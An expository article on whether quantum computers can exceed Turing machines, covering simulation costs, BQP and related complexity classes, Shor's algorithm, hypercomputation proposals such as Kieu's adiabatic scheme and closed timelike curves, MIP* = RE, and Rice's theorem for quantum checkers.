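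If a quantum machine with an oracle for A decides a problem, that problem is Turing-reducible to A. The converse also holds, because Bennett's construction lets a quantum machine with the oracle run any ordinary program that uses it. Quantum computation therefore doesn't change the Turing degrees. When A is the empty set, this gives the result for quantum computers without an oracle. It also follows that a quantum computer with an oracle for the halting problem can't decide whether an arbitrary program halts on every input.

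A quantum machine can need far fewer queries than an ordinary one. In one of Bernstein and Vazirani's examples, the oracle hides a string k of n bits. Given a string x, it returns whether the number of positions where x and k both have a 1 is odd or even. An ordinary machine needs at least n queries to find k, since each answer supplies only one bit. Exactly n are enough if it queries each string that contains a single 1. A quantum machine needs two queries, whatever the length of k, because it can make the amplitudes of all the wrong strings cancel.

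### What the simulation costs

This does not make the simulation practical. Simulating 50 qubits this way means storing 2<sup>50</sup> complex amplitudes, about 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup>. At 16 bytes each, they need 18 petabytes (18 million gigabytes), and each further qubit doubles the total. *Refined Criteria for QRAM Error Suppression via Efficient Large-Scale QRAM Simulator* (2025) gives the method's running time as proportional to m × 2<sup>n</sup> for m gates on n qubits.

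Adding up paths takes memory proportional only to m + n, but the time can grow as 4<sup>m</sup>, according to the survey *Simulating Quantum Computations on Classical Machines* (2023). *Near-Term Quantum Computing Techniques* (2022) calls the method impractical for any circuit with a few hundred gates.

Aaronson and Chen (2016) described a method between the two in *Complexity-Theoretic Foundations of Quantum Supremacy Experiments*. A circuit's gates fall into layers that can act at the same time. To calculate the amplitude for getting from string x to string y through d layers, we cut the circuit in the middle. For each possible string z at the cut, we multiply the amplitude for getting from x to z by the amplitude for getting from z to y, then add the products. We calculate the amplitudes for each half in the same way, cutting again until only single layers remain. This takes little memory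 because the machine keeps only one middle string at a time for each level of cutting. The number of steps grows roughly as d<sup>n+1</sup>, where n is the number of qubits.

For a circuit of 50 qubits and 1,000 two-qubit gates in 40 layers, the formulas give:

| Method | What the machine stores | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Store every amplitude | 2<sup>50</sup> amplitudes | 10<sup>18</sup> for all the final amplitudes |
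| Add up the paths | one path and a total | up to 10<sup>602</sup> for one final amplitude |
| Cut the circuit repeatedly | a few strings and totals | 10<sup>82</sup> for one final amplitude |

Real simulators often combine storing the state with summing over paths. A simulator can split 50 qubits into two groups of 25, store each group's state in about half a gigabyte, and sum over paths only for the gates that connect the groups. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of connecting gates, so the method suits circuits with few of them.

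Some large circuits are easy to simulate. If every gate sends each string to just one string, as the Toffoli gate does, a given input has only one path to follow, however many qubits there are. Circuits with few useful paths can also be manageable. *Bidirectional Path Integral Monte Carlo Simulation of Quantum Circuits* (2026) reports simulating circuits of up to 4,096 qubits, whose full list of amplitudes would have 2<sup>4096</sup> entries. The simulation sampled about 17 million pairs of path segments from circuits in which very few paths had a non-zero amplitude. This is good evidence about those circuits, but it doesn't give a fast way to simulate quantum circuits in general.

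### BQP and the classical classes around it

Complexity theorists compare quantum and ordinary computers by the classes of problems they can solve. BQP is the class of problems a quantum computer can solve with bounded error in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n<sup>3</sup>. BPP is the corresponding class for ordinary computers that can toss coins. Every problem in BPP is also in BQP, because a quantum computer can run the same program and make its own coin tosses.

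The path method shows that BQP lies inside PSPACE, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If a quantum machine takes polynomially many steps, each path is only polynomially long, and O(log T) digits per amplitude are enough. A Turing machine can therefore add up all the paths in polynomial memory.

Bernstein and Vazirani also prove a tighter limit, the class P<sup>#P</sup>, following a suggestion by Leslie Valiant. The class #P ("sharp P") contains counting problems, which ask how many strings of a given length pass a test that an ordinary computer can run quickly. P<sup>#P</sup> contains the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time with an oracle for such counts.

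Bernstein and Vazirani in effect turn a sum over paths into a count of strings. If a path contributes 3/8, they count three of the eight three-bit strings for that path. Dividing the total count over all paths by eight gives the sum. A count can't be negative, so they count the positive and negative contributions separately, and do this for both the real and imaginary parts. From these four counts, subtracting the negative count from the positive one for each part gives the amplitude closely enough to tell "yes" from "no". BQP therefore lies inside P<sup>#P</sup>, which lies inside PSPACE because a machine can make the counts by trying every string in turn.

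Watrous describes a still smaller class, PP, that contains BQP. PP is like BPP without the fixed margin, so a problem belongs to it if a coin-tossing machine outputs "yes" with probability above 1/2, however slightly, on exactly the yes-instances. Removing the margin from BQP also gives PP. In polynomial time, then, a quantum computer and a coin-tossing computer solve the same problems if any bias counts as an answer. If quantum computers have an advantage on yes-or-no problems, it is that they can sometimes make the bias large enough to detect.

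Every problem in PSPACE is decidable. A computer with a fixed amount of memory has only finitely many configurations, so it must either halt or repeat one, and a second program can detect the repetition. The problems that quantum computers can solve in polynomial time are all in PSPACE, so they lie well within what a Turing machine can decide.

Nobody has proved that BQP is larger than BPP. A proof would also show that some problems in PSPACE have no polynomial-time solution on an ordinary computer, and complexity theorists have been unable to prove even that. They believe in a quantum advantage because of particular algorithms and results about oracles. For example, Bernstein and Vazirani nest their hidden-string problem inside itself many times and prove that, with a suitable oracle, a quantum machine can solve it in polynomial time and a classical randomized machine can't.

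### Shor's algorithm and the extended Church-Turing thesis

Aaronson and Chen state the extended Church-Turing thesis as the claim that a Turing machine, with or without coin tosses, can simulate every physical process with at most polynomial overhead. Richard Feynman had already pointed out in 1982 that the natural way of simulating a quantum system on an ordinary computer slows down exponentially as the system grows, which poses a difficulty for the thesis.

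Peter Shor's factoring algorithm of 1994 made the difficulty much more serious. It finds the factors of a whole number N in polynomial time, and nobody knows an ordinary algorithm that does so. To factor 15, choose a number that shares no factor with it, such as 7, and look at the remainders when 15 divides the powers of 7. They are 7, 4, 13, 1, and then the sequence repeats, so its period is 4. Half of 4 is 2, and 7<sup>2</sup> is 49. The numbers on either side, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. (Some starting numbers don't work, and one then tries another.)

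An ordinary computer can do all of this, but finding the period is the slow part. For a number with several hundred digits, the period may itself have hundreds of digits, so listing the remainders until they repeat would take far too long. Shor's algorithm puts all the remainders into a superposition and uses interference to make it likely that measurements will reveal the period. The rest of the calculation is ordinary arithmetic.

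Factoring was decidable long before Shor's algorithm appeared in 1994. A Turing machine can factor any number N by dividing it by each number up to its square root, but for a 600-digit number that could take about 10<sup>300</sup> divisions, far too many to carry out. Shor's algorithm finds the same factors in few enough steps for a large quantum computer to finish. It is therefore evidence against the extended Church–Turing thesis but doesn't affect the original one.

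Even as evidence against the extended thesis, it depends on there being no fast ordinary method of factoring, which nobody has proved, and on someone being able to build a large enough quantum computer. The March 2024 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Computing* (2006) still listed both questions as open.

No finite experiment could refute the extended thesis, as Aaronson and Chen point out, because it concerns how running times grow as problems get larger without limit. They would still count it as strong evidence against the thesis if a quantum device beat the best classical simulation by a factor of around 10<sup>15</sup> and the gap widened exponentially with problem size, as theory predicts. In 2019 a team at Google announced that its quantum processor had performed a task for which no efficient classical algorithm was known. By 2022, according to the Stanford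 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other researchers had found a classical algorithm that outperformed the processor. The dispute was over how long an ordinary computer would take to do the task, not whether it could do it.

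## Quantum schemes claimed to go beyond Turing machines

The proof that a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer relies on the standard model, in which amplitudes are computable, a computation consists of finitely many steps of limited precision, and causes come before effects. Proposals for hypercomputation, which means computing or deciding what no Turing machine can, drop one of these conditions. Some are mathematically sound, but it is doubtful whether anyone could build the devices.

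### Amplitudes that store the answers

In *Quantum Computability* (1997), Adleman, DeMarrais and Huang dropped the requirement that amplitudes be computable. They proved that quantum machines with arbitrary amplitudes can decide sets of every Turing degree, including the degree of the halting problem, in polynomial time with bounded error.

A quantum scheme can go beyond Turing machines by encoding infinitely many answers in a single amplitude. Let λ be the number between 0 and 1 whose nth decimal digit is 6 if program n halts on a blank tape and 3 if it runs forever. If programs 1 and 3 halt and program 2 does not, λ begins 0.636. Suppose a gate turns a qubit at 0 into one with amplitude √λ on 1. Measuring that qubit gives 1 with probability λ.

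To find out whether program n halts, we prepare and measure the qubit 10<sup>2n</sup> times and use the fraction of 1s as an estimate of λ. The typical error is half a unit in the nth decimal place. Since every digit is a 3 or a 6, that is accurate enough to identify the nth digit about 99 per cent of the time. Program 1 takes 100 measurements. Program 10 takes 10<sup>20</sup> measurements, which would last about 3,000 years at a billion a second. But the number is finite for every program, so the machine decides halting.

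This counts as polynomial time if we write the question about program n as a row of 10<sup>2n</sup> 1s, because the number of measurements then equals the length of the input. The rewritten problem has the same Turing degree as the original, and the construction also works for any other set of numbers.

The result depends on estimating a probability. In *NQP = co-C=P*, Yamakami and Yao (1998) studied quantum machines that accept an input whenever the probability of answering "yes" is not zero. They found that arbitrary complex amplitudes do not let these machines decide more problems in polynomial time. Whether a sum of products of amplitudes is exactly zero depends on the algebraic relations between the amplitudes, so a machine that tests only for zero cannot determine their digits.

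An ordinary coin that lands heads with probability λ would do the same job as the gate. Hodges (2005), in *Can quantum computing solve classically unsolvable problems?*, summarises a 1956 theorem by Claude Shannon and three colleagues. A machine that tosses a fair coin, or a coin with any computable bias, can decide only what a Turing machine can. If the bias is an uncomputable number λ, the machine can decide whatever a Turing machine could decide with λ as its oracle, because the uncomputable information was already built into the coin's bias.

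Nobody knows how to set the gate to λ, because an engineer would need the digits of λ, and therefore the answers to the halting problem. A gate accurate to 20 decimal places would answer correctly for about 20 programs, and a Turing machine could store those answers in a list. Even if a gate happened to have the right setting, nobody could fully test it, because running a program can never confirm that it runs forever.

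Bernstein and Vazirani's precision bound makes the difficulty worse. Suitably rounded amplitudes give almost the same results in any finite run, so any completed experiment is consistent with computable amplitudes.

### Random bits

An endless series of quantum measurements that act as fair coin tosses would, with probability 1, produce a sequence of 0s and 1s that no Turing machine can generate. The computable infinite sequences fit in a numbered list, and the tosses have zero chance of matching any particular one. Tien Kieu (2005), in *Hypercomputability of Quantum Adiabatic Processes*, says one could call this a form of hypercomputation, though nobody can exploit it for computing.

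To decide a problem, a machine needs bits that depend on the answer. Fair coin tosses don't, because all outcomes are equally likely whether or not a program halts. They can help a machine choose which possibilities to check, but a Turing machine can check them all.

Smith (2005), in *Three counterexamples refuting Kieu's plan for "quantum adiabatic hypercomputation"*, proves that a Turing machine can decide anything a coin-tossing program can, provided the program has bounded error and finishes in finite expected time. The proof follows every branch, as in the simulation of a quantum computer. The Turing machine runs the program on all 2<sup>n</sup> strings of n bits, using each string as the coin tosses. It increases n until fewer than 1 per cent of the runs need more bits, then takes the majority answer. With n = 10 there are 1,024 strings. If 700 runs end in "yes", 320 in "no" and 4 need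 more bits, the answer is "yes". A coin-tossing program that decided halting could therefore be converted into an ordinary program that did so.

### Kieu's procedure for Hilbert's tenth problem

Kieu claimed in 2001 that a quantum procedure could solve Hilbert's tenth problem, the question about whole-number solutions of polynomial equations that Matiyasevich had shown to be undecidable. The procedure encodes the equation in the energy of a physical system and looks for the system's lowest-energy state, called the ground state, without using gates.

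The system has one part for each unknown, and each part can hold any number of identical particles, including zero. Kieu makes the energy of each arrangement equal to the square of the polynomial's value at those particle counts. For the equation x − 3 = 0, the energies for x = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 9, 4, 1 and 0, and the lowest energy is 0 because x = 3 is a solution. For 3x − 4 = 0, the energies are 16, 1, 4 and 25. The lowest is 1, so no whole number solves the equation. In general, the ground state has energy 0 exactly when the equation has a whole-number solution.

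As Kieu (2003), in *Quantum adiabatic algorithm for Hilbert's tenth problem*, sets it out, the procedure is:

1. Put the system in the known ground state of a simple Hamiltonian H<sub>I</sub>. (A Hamiltonian is the mathematical object that fixes a system's energies and how its state changes.)
2. Over a time T, change the Hamiltonian gradually from H<sub>I</sub> to the one that encodes the equation, H<sub>P</sub>. At time t it is (1 − t/T)H<sub>I</sub> + (t/T)H<sub>P</sub>.
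3. Measure how many particles each part holds. Repeat the experiment to estimate the probability of the most common result.
4. If that probability is 1/2 or less, increase T and start again.
5. If it is above 1/2, take that result as the ground state and put its numbers into the equation.

The quantum adiabatic theorem guarantees that a slow enough change leaves the system in its ground state with a probability as close to 1 as we like, provided the lowest energy level never meets another. It doesn't specify how slow the change must be. Kieu addressed this with the test in steps 4 and 5, which is reliable only if no state other than the ground state can ever have a probability above 1/2. He proved this for systems with two states and argued that it also held for systems with infinitely many.

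Smith showed that the test fails for four states. In his first example, the second-lowest state ends with a probability of 91 per cent and the ground state with 9 per cent. In an optimised example, the wrong state's probability exceeded 99.999 per cent, so raising the threshold from 1/2 to, say, 16/17 would not fix the test.

Kieu objected that his own Hamiltonians had a special structure. Smith then used Hamiltonians from Kieu's construction for an equation in one unknown, keeping only the states with 0 to 4 particles. The final energies of these states were 2, 4, 5, 3 and 1 respectively, so the four-particle state was the ground state. At T = 13.3444, measurement gave zero particles more than 99.9 per cent of the time, so Kieu's test would have stopped there and identified the wrong state as the ground state. Kieu confirmed the calculation. The error arises because the two lowest energy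 levels almost touch about three-quarters of the way through the run, and nearly all the probability passes to the upper one.

Such an error matters most when the answer is "no solution". Anyone can check a claimed solution by substitution, but a wrong state with energy above 0 looks exactly like evidence that no solution exists.

In *On the identification of the ground state based on occupation probabilities* (2006), Kieu blamed the failure on the cut to five states. It disappeared when he treated the edge of the reduced system differently, or when he raised a parameter of the starting state from Smith's value of 1 to above 2. He suggested using a candidate ground state to decide how large the parameter should be, but a wrong candidate could make it too small for a true minimum that lies at much larger numbers. In *Reply to Andrew Hodges* (2006), he accepted that his earlier condition was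 insufficient and said he had since found a proof of the test.

Kieu's scheme also has a more general problem that does not depend on Smith's examples. In step 3, Kieu lets the user calculate the probabilities from the Schrödinger equation, which describes how a quantum state changes, instead of measuring them. If a Turing machine can do that calculation to any required accuracy, a correct test would make the whole procedure an ordinary algorithm for an undecidable problem, which cannot exist. Kieu therefore needs both a correct test and a physical process that no Turing machine can simulate.

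Smith drew a positive result from the same reasoning. If a Turing machine can simulate these systems for any finite time, no algorithm can calculate how large T must be. Some finite T is enough for each equation, but finding it is as hard as the original problem.

Hodges argued that the scheme would fail even if the mathematics could be repaired, because it needs infinite precision. The equation x<sup>2</sup> − 2y<sup>2</sup> = 0, for example, has no whole-number solution with x at least 1, because √2 is irrational. But if the equipment represents the coefficient 2 as 1.999396, an error of 0.03 per cent, then x = 707 and y = 500 is an exact solution, and the energy of the corresponding state falls from 22,801 to 0. A smaller error only moves the false solutions to larger numbers, and the procedure is supposed to cover numbers of every size. Standard quantum computing avoids this problem because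 it tolerates small errors.

Kieu replied that each equation needs only finite precision, because checking some finite range of numbers is always enough to settle it, and that no known law of physics limits how precise instruments can be. Such a range exists, but no algorithm can find it for every equation, so nobody would know when the equipment was precise enough. He also pointed to experiments on ultracold atoms that in effect carry out the procedure for equations of the form x − m = 0, but those equations can be solved by inspection, so the experiments don't test the hard cases. He suggested that errors might average out over many runs, but this requires the coefficients to have exactly the right average, which he said was unclear.

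Few specialists have accepted Kieu's proposal. The logician Martin Davis wrote in *Tien Kieu and the Quantum Adiabatic Theorem* (2004) that Kieu had failed to convince experts on the quantum adiabatic theorem, which he was using. In *Quantum Hypercomputation* (2007), Hagar and Korolev still found the scheme inadequate after Kieu's replies.

### Computers that send data into their own past

Some solutions to Einstein's equations contain closed timelike curves, which are paths through space and time that return to their own past. Nobody knows whether such paths can exist. If they could, a computer might receive its own output as its input.

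Sending information back in time seems to lead to contradictions. Suppose a computer receives a bit from the future, reverses it and sends it back. If the bit is 0 it has to be 1, and if it is 1 it has to be 0. In 1991 Deutsch proposed avoiding this by requiring only that the probabilities be consistent. A bit that is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2 each has the same probabilities after reversal, so it can go round the loop without contradiction. A state that a process leaves unchanged is called a fixed point.

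The consistency requirement can be used to search. Suppose exactly one of the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 has a property that the computer can recognise. The computer passes that number on unchanged and replaces any other number with the next one, with 0 following 3. If the right number is 2, then 0 leads to 1, 1 to 2, and 3 to 0. Any probability on the other numbers would move towards 2, so the only consistent history is one in which 2 arrives from the future, passes the test and is sent back.

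Aaronson and Watrous (2008), in *Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent*, showed that a computer with access to a closed timelike curve could solve exactly the problems in PSPACE, whether it was quantum or classical, if both the curve and the computation inside it had polynomial size. Every problem in PSPACE is decidable, so such a computer would be enormously faster but could not decide anything a Turing machine can't.

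Aaronson, Bavarian and Gueltrini (2016), in *Computability Theory of Closed Timelike Curves*, removed the size limit and found that the computer could then decide halting. It sends back a transcript of the first few steps of a program P. When a transcript arrives, the computer does one of three things:

- If the transcript is genuine and shows P halting, it passes the transcript on unchanged and outputs "halts".
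- If the transcript is genuine but P has not halted yet, it outputs "runs forever" and tosses a fair coin. On heads it adds the next step, and on tails it goes back to an empty transcript.
- If the transcript is not genuine, it outputs "runs forever" and replaces it with an empty one.

If P halts, all the probability ends up on the complete transcript, since nothing leads away from it, and the output is "halts". If P runs forever, the only consistent distribution gives the empty transcript probability 1/2, the one-step transcript 1/4, the two-step transcript 1/8 and so on, and the output is always "runs forever". The transcript then shows only one step of P on average, but it still proves that P runs forever, because an incomplete transcript cannot appear in any consistent history if P halts.

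Aaronson and colleagues also proved that these machines can decide exactly the problems that are Turing-reducible to the halting problem. They still can't decide whether an arbitrary program halts on every input. Quantum and classical versions again decide the same problems, so the extra power comes from the loop.

Even if closed timelike curves exist, the construction might fail, because the computer's entire physical state has to be consistent, including more than its data. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a computer that drifts round the loop with melted circuit boards, which is consistent but produces no answer. Deutsch thought something like this would happen instead of the computation, while Aaronson and colleagues regard it as an open question about physics.

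A rival model, due to Seth Lloyd and colleagues, keeps only the runs in which the data return to their starting value. To test whether a program P halts, the machine stops at once with probability 0.01 and outputs "runs forever". Otherwise it runs P and outputs "halts" if P stops. At least 99 per cent of the runs that stop give the right answer, but the method requires discarding the runs that never stop, which no observer can identify in finite time. Aaronson and colleagues show that if every run must stop with probability 1, the model decides only what a Turing machine can.

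### MIP\* = RE

A theorem from 2020 is easier to mistake for hypercomputation, because it concerns halting and assumes only ordinary quantum mechanics. It is about interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited computing time questions provers with unlimited computing power who may lie. With two provers who can't communicate, the verifier can compare their answers to look for inconsistencies. If the provers share no entanglement, a polynomial-time verifier can check only decidable problems, though some of them are extremely hard.

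Measurements on entangled particles give results that match more closely than any plan agreed in advance would allow, although the provers can't use them to send messages. Ji, Natarajan, Vidick and colleagues (2020), in *MIP\* = RE*, proved that if the provers share entanglement, the verifier can check every semi-decidable problem. MIP\* stands for the problems checkable this way, and RE for the semi-decidable problems. The verifier turns a program into a set of questions. Some strategy always convinces the verifier if the program halts, but no strategy succeeds with probability above 1/2 if it runs forever. Repeating the test makes a wrong acceptance as unlikely as we like.

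The verifier still can't decide halting, because when the provers fail, it can't tell whether the program runs forever or the program halts and the provers used a bad strategy. The theorem provides a way to prove that a program halts, but not that it runs forever. To decide halting, the verifier would need a guarantee that the provers were using the best possible strategy, which nobody can provide. To convince the verifier that a program halts, the provers don't need to compute anything a Turing machine can't. They can run the program until it stops and then work out a strategy.

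The benefit of entangled provers is faster checking. We could always confirm that a program halts by running it, but that might take longer than any computable function of the program's length. With entangled provers, the verifier's time is polynomial in that length.

An ordinary computer can search through strategies that use more and more entanglement, finding better lower bounds on the provers' best chance of success. If the program halts, one of these bounds will eventually exceed 1/2. An algorithm that could also find upper bounds converging to that best chance would decide halting, so the theorem implies that no such algorithm exists.

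*Resource dependent undecidability* (Antony, 2021) describes another way quantum physics can seem to make an undecidable problem decidable. Each question has the form "Is some particular quantum effect possible, or does program i halt?" In a world with only classical physics, the first part is false, so the answer depends on whether the program halts. In a quantum world, the first part is true, so the answer is always "yes". The same wording therefore describes a different problem in each world, and Antony stresses that halting itself remains undecidable in both. A Turing machine can also print "yes" every time, so the quantum computer has no advantage.

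### The physical Church-Turing thesis

A Turing machine can provably simulate the standard quantum model. The physical Church-Turing thesis, however, is a claim about every device that could exist in nature, so physics could turn out to contradict it.

People disagree about how much of this Church and Turing had in mind. Hodges argues that they were writing about machines as well as human calculators, and notes that in 1937 Church described a computing machine that occupies a finite space and has parts of finite size. He thinks such limits are essential. Without them, one could imagine an infinite book that lists all the answers. The machine that performs each step in half the time of the previous step breaks a similar limit. If its first step takes one second, its 145th takes less than the Planck time, about 5 × 10<sup>−44</sup> seconds, below which physicists don't expect the ordinary idea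 of time to hold.

Physical theories can contain uncomputable quantities without violating the thesis. Smith proved that no algorithm can calculate the lowest energy of every system in the class that Kieu used, even to within 1/3. Cooling a system and measuring its energy may not reveal the answer, because the system can take a very long time to reach its lowest state. Carbon's lowest state is thought to be graphite, yet tiny diamonds in meteorites have lasted for billions of years. Smith showed that if a Turing machine can simulate these systems for finite times, no algorithm can put an upper limit on how long the cooling will take, so an experimenter who measured an energy above zero would never know whether to keep waiting.

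Hodges gives a reason to doubt any scheme that relies on a theory being exactly right. The simplest quantum description of the hydrogen atom explains the light the atom emits very well, but a more accurate description has to include relativity, then quantum fields, and eventually the curvature of space and time. Physicists can use the simple version because these corrections change its predictions only slightly. But whether a number is computable depends on its infinite sequence of digits, and changing any finite number of them makes no difference. Experiments that confirm a theory to 12 decimal places therefore provide no evidence about whether an amplitude is computable.

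This argument supports caution but doesn't prove the thesis. The physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that measurement outcomes, which current theory treats as random, follow an unknown, noncomputable law. If he were right, the physical thesis might be false. The theorem about the standard model would still hold, because that model is based on current quantum mechanics, part of which Penrose's law would replace.

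A device that broke the thesis would be hard to recognise. Suppose a machine had answered a million questions about halting, and nobody had found a mistake. We could confirm its "halts" answers by running the programs, and mathematicians could prove some of the others, but a Turing machine with all million answers stored in a list could have given the same ones. To believe that the device would keep being right, we would need a well-tested physical theory that explained how it worked.

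## Rice's theorem when the checker is a quantum computer

People who check programs usually want to know more than whether a program stops, such as whether it ever deletes a file or always sorts a list correctly. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no Turing machine can answer any question of this kind for every program. Because a Turing machine can simulate a quantum computer, his theorem also limits quantum checkers.

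### The theorem and its proof

By Rice's theorem, every non-trivial semantic property of programs is undecidable, which means no Turing machine can take an arbitrary program and always halt with the right answer about whether it has the property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. It is semantic if it depends only on the function a program computes, so two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it, however different their code is. Programs that compute the same function must also run forever on the same inputs.

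Suppose we want to know whether a program outputs the word DELETE on at least one input. Take any program M and any input x, and write a new program W that ignores its own input and does the following:

1. Run M on x and discard whatever M outputs.
2. If that run ends, output DELETE.

W outputs DELETE on every input if M halts on x, and otherwise never gets past step 1 and outputs nothing. A checker that could determine whether W ever outputs DELETE would therefore determine whether M halts on x. W can be written mechanically and never has to be run, so the checker would decide the halting problem and cannot exist.

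Bédard shows that the same construction works for any non-trivial semantic property. Let L be a program that runs forever on every input, and suppose that L lacks the property. Some program K has it, because the property is non-trivial. W now runs M on x and, if M halts, runs K on W's own input. If M halts on x, W computes the same function as K and so has the property. If M runs forever on x, W computes the same function as L and so lacks it. If L has the property, we choose a K that lacks it and reverse the checker's answers.

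Bédard's example is the function that adds 1 to a number. It is easy to see that the two-rule machine for this is correct, but infinitely many other programs compute the same function in roundabout ways, and no algorithm can recognise all of them without also accepting some program that computes something else.

Hemaspaandra and Rothe, in *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, state a stronger version, in which either the halting problem or its complement is many-one reducible to the problem of deciding whether a program has the property. If L has the property, the complement reduces to it. L never outputs anything, so it has the property of never outputting DELETE, and W has that property exactly when M runs forever on x. An algorithm that semi-decided this property would therefore semi-decide whether M runs forever on x, which no algorithm can do.

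It is easier to confirm that a program does output DELETE on some input. We can run it on input 1 for one step, then on inputs 1 and 2 for two steps each, then on inputs 1 to 3 for three steps each, and so on. This kind of testing eventually finds such an input if one exists, but no algorithm can approve every program that never outputs DELETE without also approving some that do output it.

### What the theorem leaves out

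Rice's theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's code, because two programs can compute the same function with different code. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) calls such properties syntactic and notes that they are very easy to decide. For example, an algorithm can count a program's rules or search its text for the word DELETE. The search doesn't settle whether the program will output DELETE, since a program can assemble the word one letter at a time.

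What a program does within a fixed number of steps is also decidable. For example, Hemaspaandra and Rothe ask whether a machine runs for at least seven steps on input 1776, which we can find out by running it for seven steps. We can even decide whether a program outputs DELETE within a million steps on at least one input, because in that time it can read only about a million cells of its input. The number of cases to try is therefore finite, although it is more than 2<sup>1,000,000</sup>.

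Other properties concern how a machine runs rather than which function it computes. Some of these, such as whether a machine ever prints the symbol 0, even if it later erases it, are undecidable for reasons separate from Rice's theorem. Others are decidable, such as whether a machine ever moves its head to the left on a given input. Until it moves left, it can't return to a cell it has left, and once it has passed its input, every cell ahead is blank. Its behaviour from then on depends only on its state and the symbol under its head. There are finitely many combinations of the two, so the machine soon halts, moves left or repeats a combination. If it repeats one, it will never move left.

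Whether Rice's theorem covers a question can depend on the version. Hemaspaandra and Rothe state it for the set of inputs a machine accepts. That set is the same whether the machine rejects an input or runs forever on it, so their version doesn't cover the question of whether a machine fails to halt on some input. They point out that this question is undecidable anyway. The version for partial functions does cover it, because the function a machine computes is undefined on the inputs where the machine doesn't halt.

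The theorem also doesn't rule out settling the question for a particular program. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) illustrates this with NP, the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly given suitable evidence. Being in NP is a non-trivial property, yet computer scientists have proved that many individual problems are in it.

### Quantum checkers and the chance of error

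A quantum computer in the standard model cannot decide any non-trivial semantic property. If it could, a Turing machine could decide the same property by simulating it, which would contradict Rice's theorem.

A quantum checker is allowed to give a wrong answer with probability up to 1/3. *An anatomy of a quantum adiabatic algorithm that transcends the Turing computability* appeals to this kind of tolerance to defend Kieu's procedure, arguing that the diagonal argument does not apply to an algorithm with a small chance of error. It quotes Turing's remark that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent.

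But the Turing machine that simulates a checker with bounded error always outputs the likelier answer, so it makes no errors. Turing's remark applies to machines that get some inputs wrong every time. Such machines are easy to build. A checker could, for example, run a program for a billion steps and output "safe" if DELETE had not appeared. It would be wrong about some programs, and rerunning it would give the same wrong answers.

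The diagonal argument also works with probabilities. Suppose a quantum checker decides, with bounded error, whether a quantum program halts with probability above 1/2. Given input i, a quantum version of the program D from the halting proof runs the checker on program i with input i and does the opposite of the result. Let d be D's own number. If D halts on d with probability above 1/2, the checker outputs "halts" with probability at least 2/3, so D loops with at least that probability. If D halts on d with probability 1/2 or less, the checker outputs "runs forever" with probability at least 2/3, so D halts with at least that probability. Both cases are contradictory, so no such checker exists.

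This argument assumes that D has a number and that D can use its input twice. Critics have questioned both assumptions for quantum programs.

### Copying the input

*The Halting Problem and the Impossible Photocopier*, an online post, points out that Turing's proof includes a step that copies the input. By the no-cloning theorem, no process can turn an arbitrary unknown quantum state into two independent copies of itself.

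A gate can copy an ordinary bit by turning 0 into 00 and 1 into 11. If we apply it to a qubit with amplitude 3/5 on 0 and 4/5 on 1, it links two qubits without cloning the state. The result has amplitude 3/5 on 00 and 4/5 on 11, so measurements of the two qubits always agree. Two independent copies would have amplitude 9/25 on 00, 12/25 on 01, 12/25 on 10 and 16/25 on 11, and their measurements would disagree about 46 per cent of the time.

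The post claims only that the proof has a hidden assumption, not that quantum computers can decide halting. Such assumptions can matter, as in one commenter's example of the primitive recursive functions, which we can think of as programs where the number of times each loop repeats is fixed before the loop starts. Every such program halts, so a program of the same kind can decide halting for all of them by always outputting "halts". The diagonal argument fails here because D has to be able to run forever, and no program of this kind can.

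A quantum computer can run forever, and it can also make the copy that the argument requires. The input is the text of a program, a string of ordinary bits that the gate above can copy perfectly. *Quantum algorithmic information theory* sets up a diagonal argument for quantum computers in this way, coding programs as strings of symbols that the machine can duplicate. The simulation proof doesn't clone a quantum state either, because the Turing machine stores amplitudes as ordinary numbers, which it can copy any number of times.

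*Life as the Explanation of the Measurement Problem* (2018) makes a similar objection. It describes a checker that takes a quantum algorithm and a register of qubits, and claims that the proof of undecidability doesn't apply to it. But the paper also grants that the quantum algorithms people design can be written as finite strings of bits, which is enough for the proof. A checker that worked for every state of the register would have to work when the register held an ordinary string, including the text of the program under test, so allowing more kinds of input makes the checker's task harder.

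As one commenter on the post suggested, an unknown quantum state supplied from outside could extend what the checker can decide if it contained information that no algorithm can produce. But this would be another version of the uncomputable amplitude, which the standard model excludes.

### Programs labelled by real numbers

In *Quantum Algorithm for Hilbert's Tenth Problem*, Kieu questioned the assumption that D has a number. He imagined a quantum checker that takes only ordinary programs as input, each coded as a whole number. D contains this checker, so D is a quantum program. Kieu argued that quantum programs cannot in general be coded as whole numbers, because even a single qubit has more possible states than there are whole numbers. If so, the checker could never receive D as input, and the contradiction would not arise.

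A device outside the numbered list could escape the contradiction, but the standard model of quantum computing doesn't provide one. A Turing machine can simulate Kieu's checker, and the simulation is an ordinary program with a whole number as its code. If we build D from the simulation, D is also an ordinary program, so the checker has to accept it as input.

Counting states instead of programs is also a mistake. A coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1, so there are more possible coins than whole numbers, but any written instructions for making a coin are finite. A quantum program in the standard model is finite too. It consists of either an ordinary program that writes out circuits, or a finite table of amplitudes together with ordinary programs that calculate them. The objection based on the number of states holds only for machines with uncomputable amplitudes.

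Srikanth (2004) restated the objection in *Computable Functions, the Church-Turing Thesis and the Quantum Measurement Problem* and offered another answer, conjecturing that each amplitude in nature is specified by a limited number of bits. All physically possible quantum programs would then fit in a numbered list, and the contradiction would return. The conjecture would settle the matter for every physical device, but it depends on a speculative theory of measurement that the theorem about standard quantum computers doesn't need.

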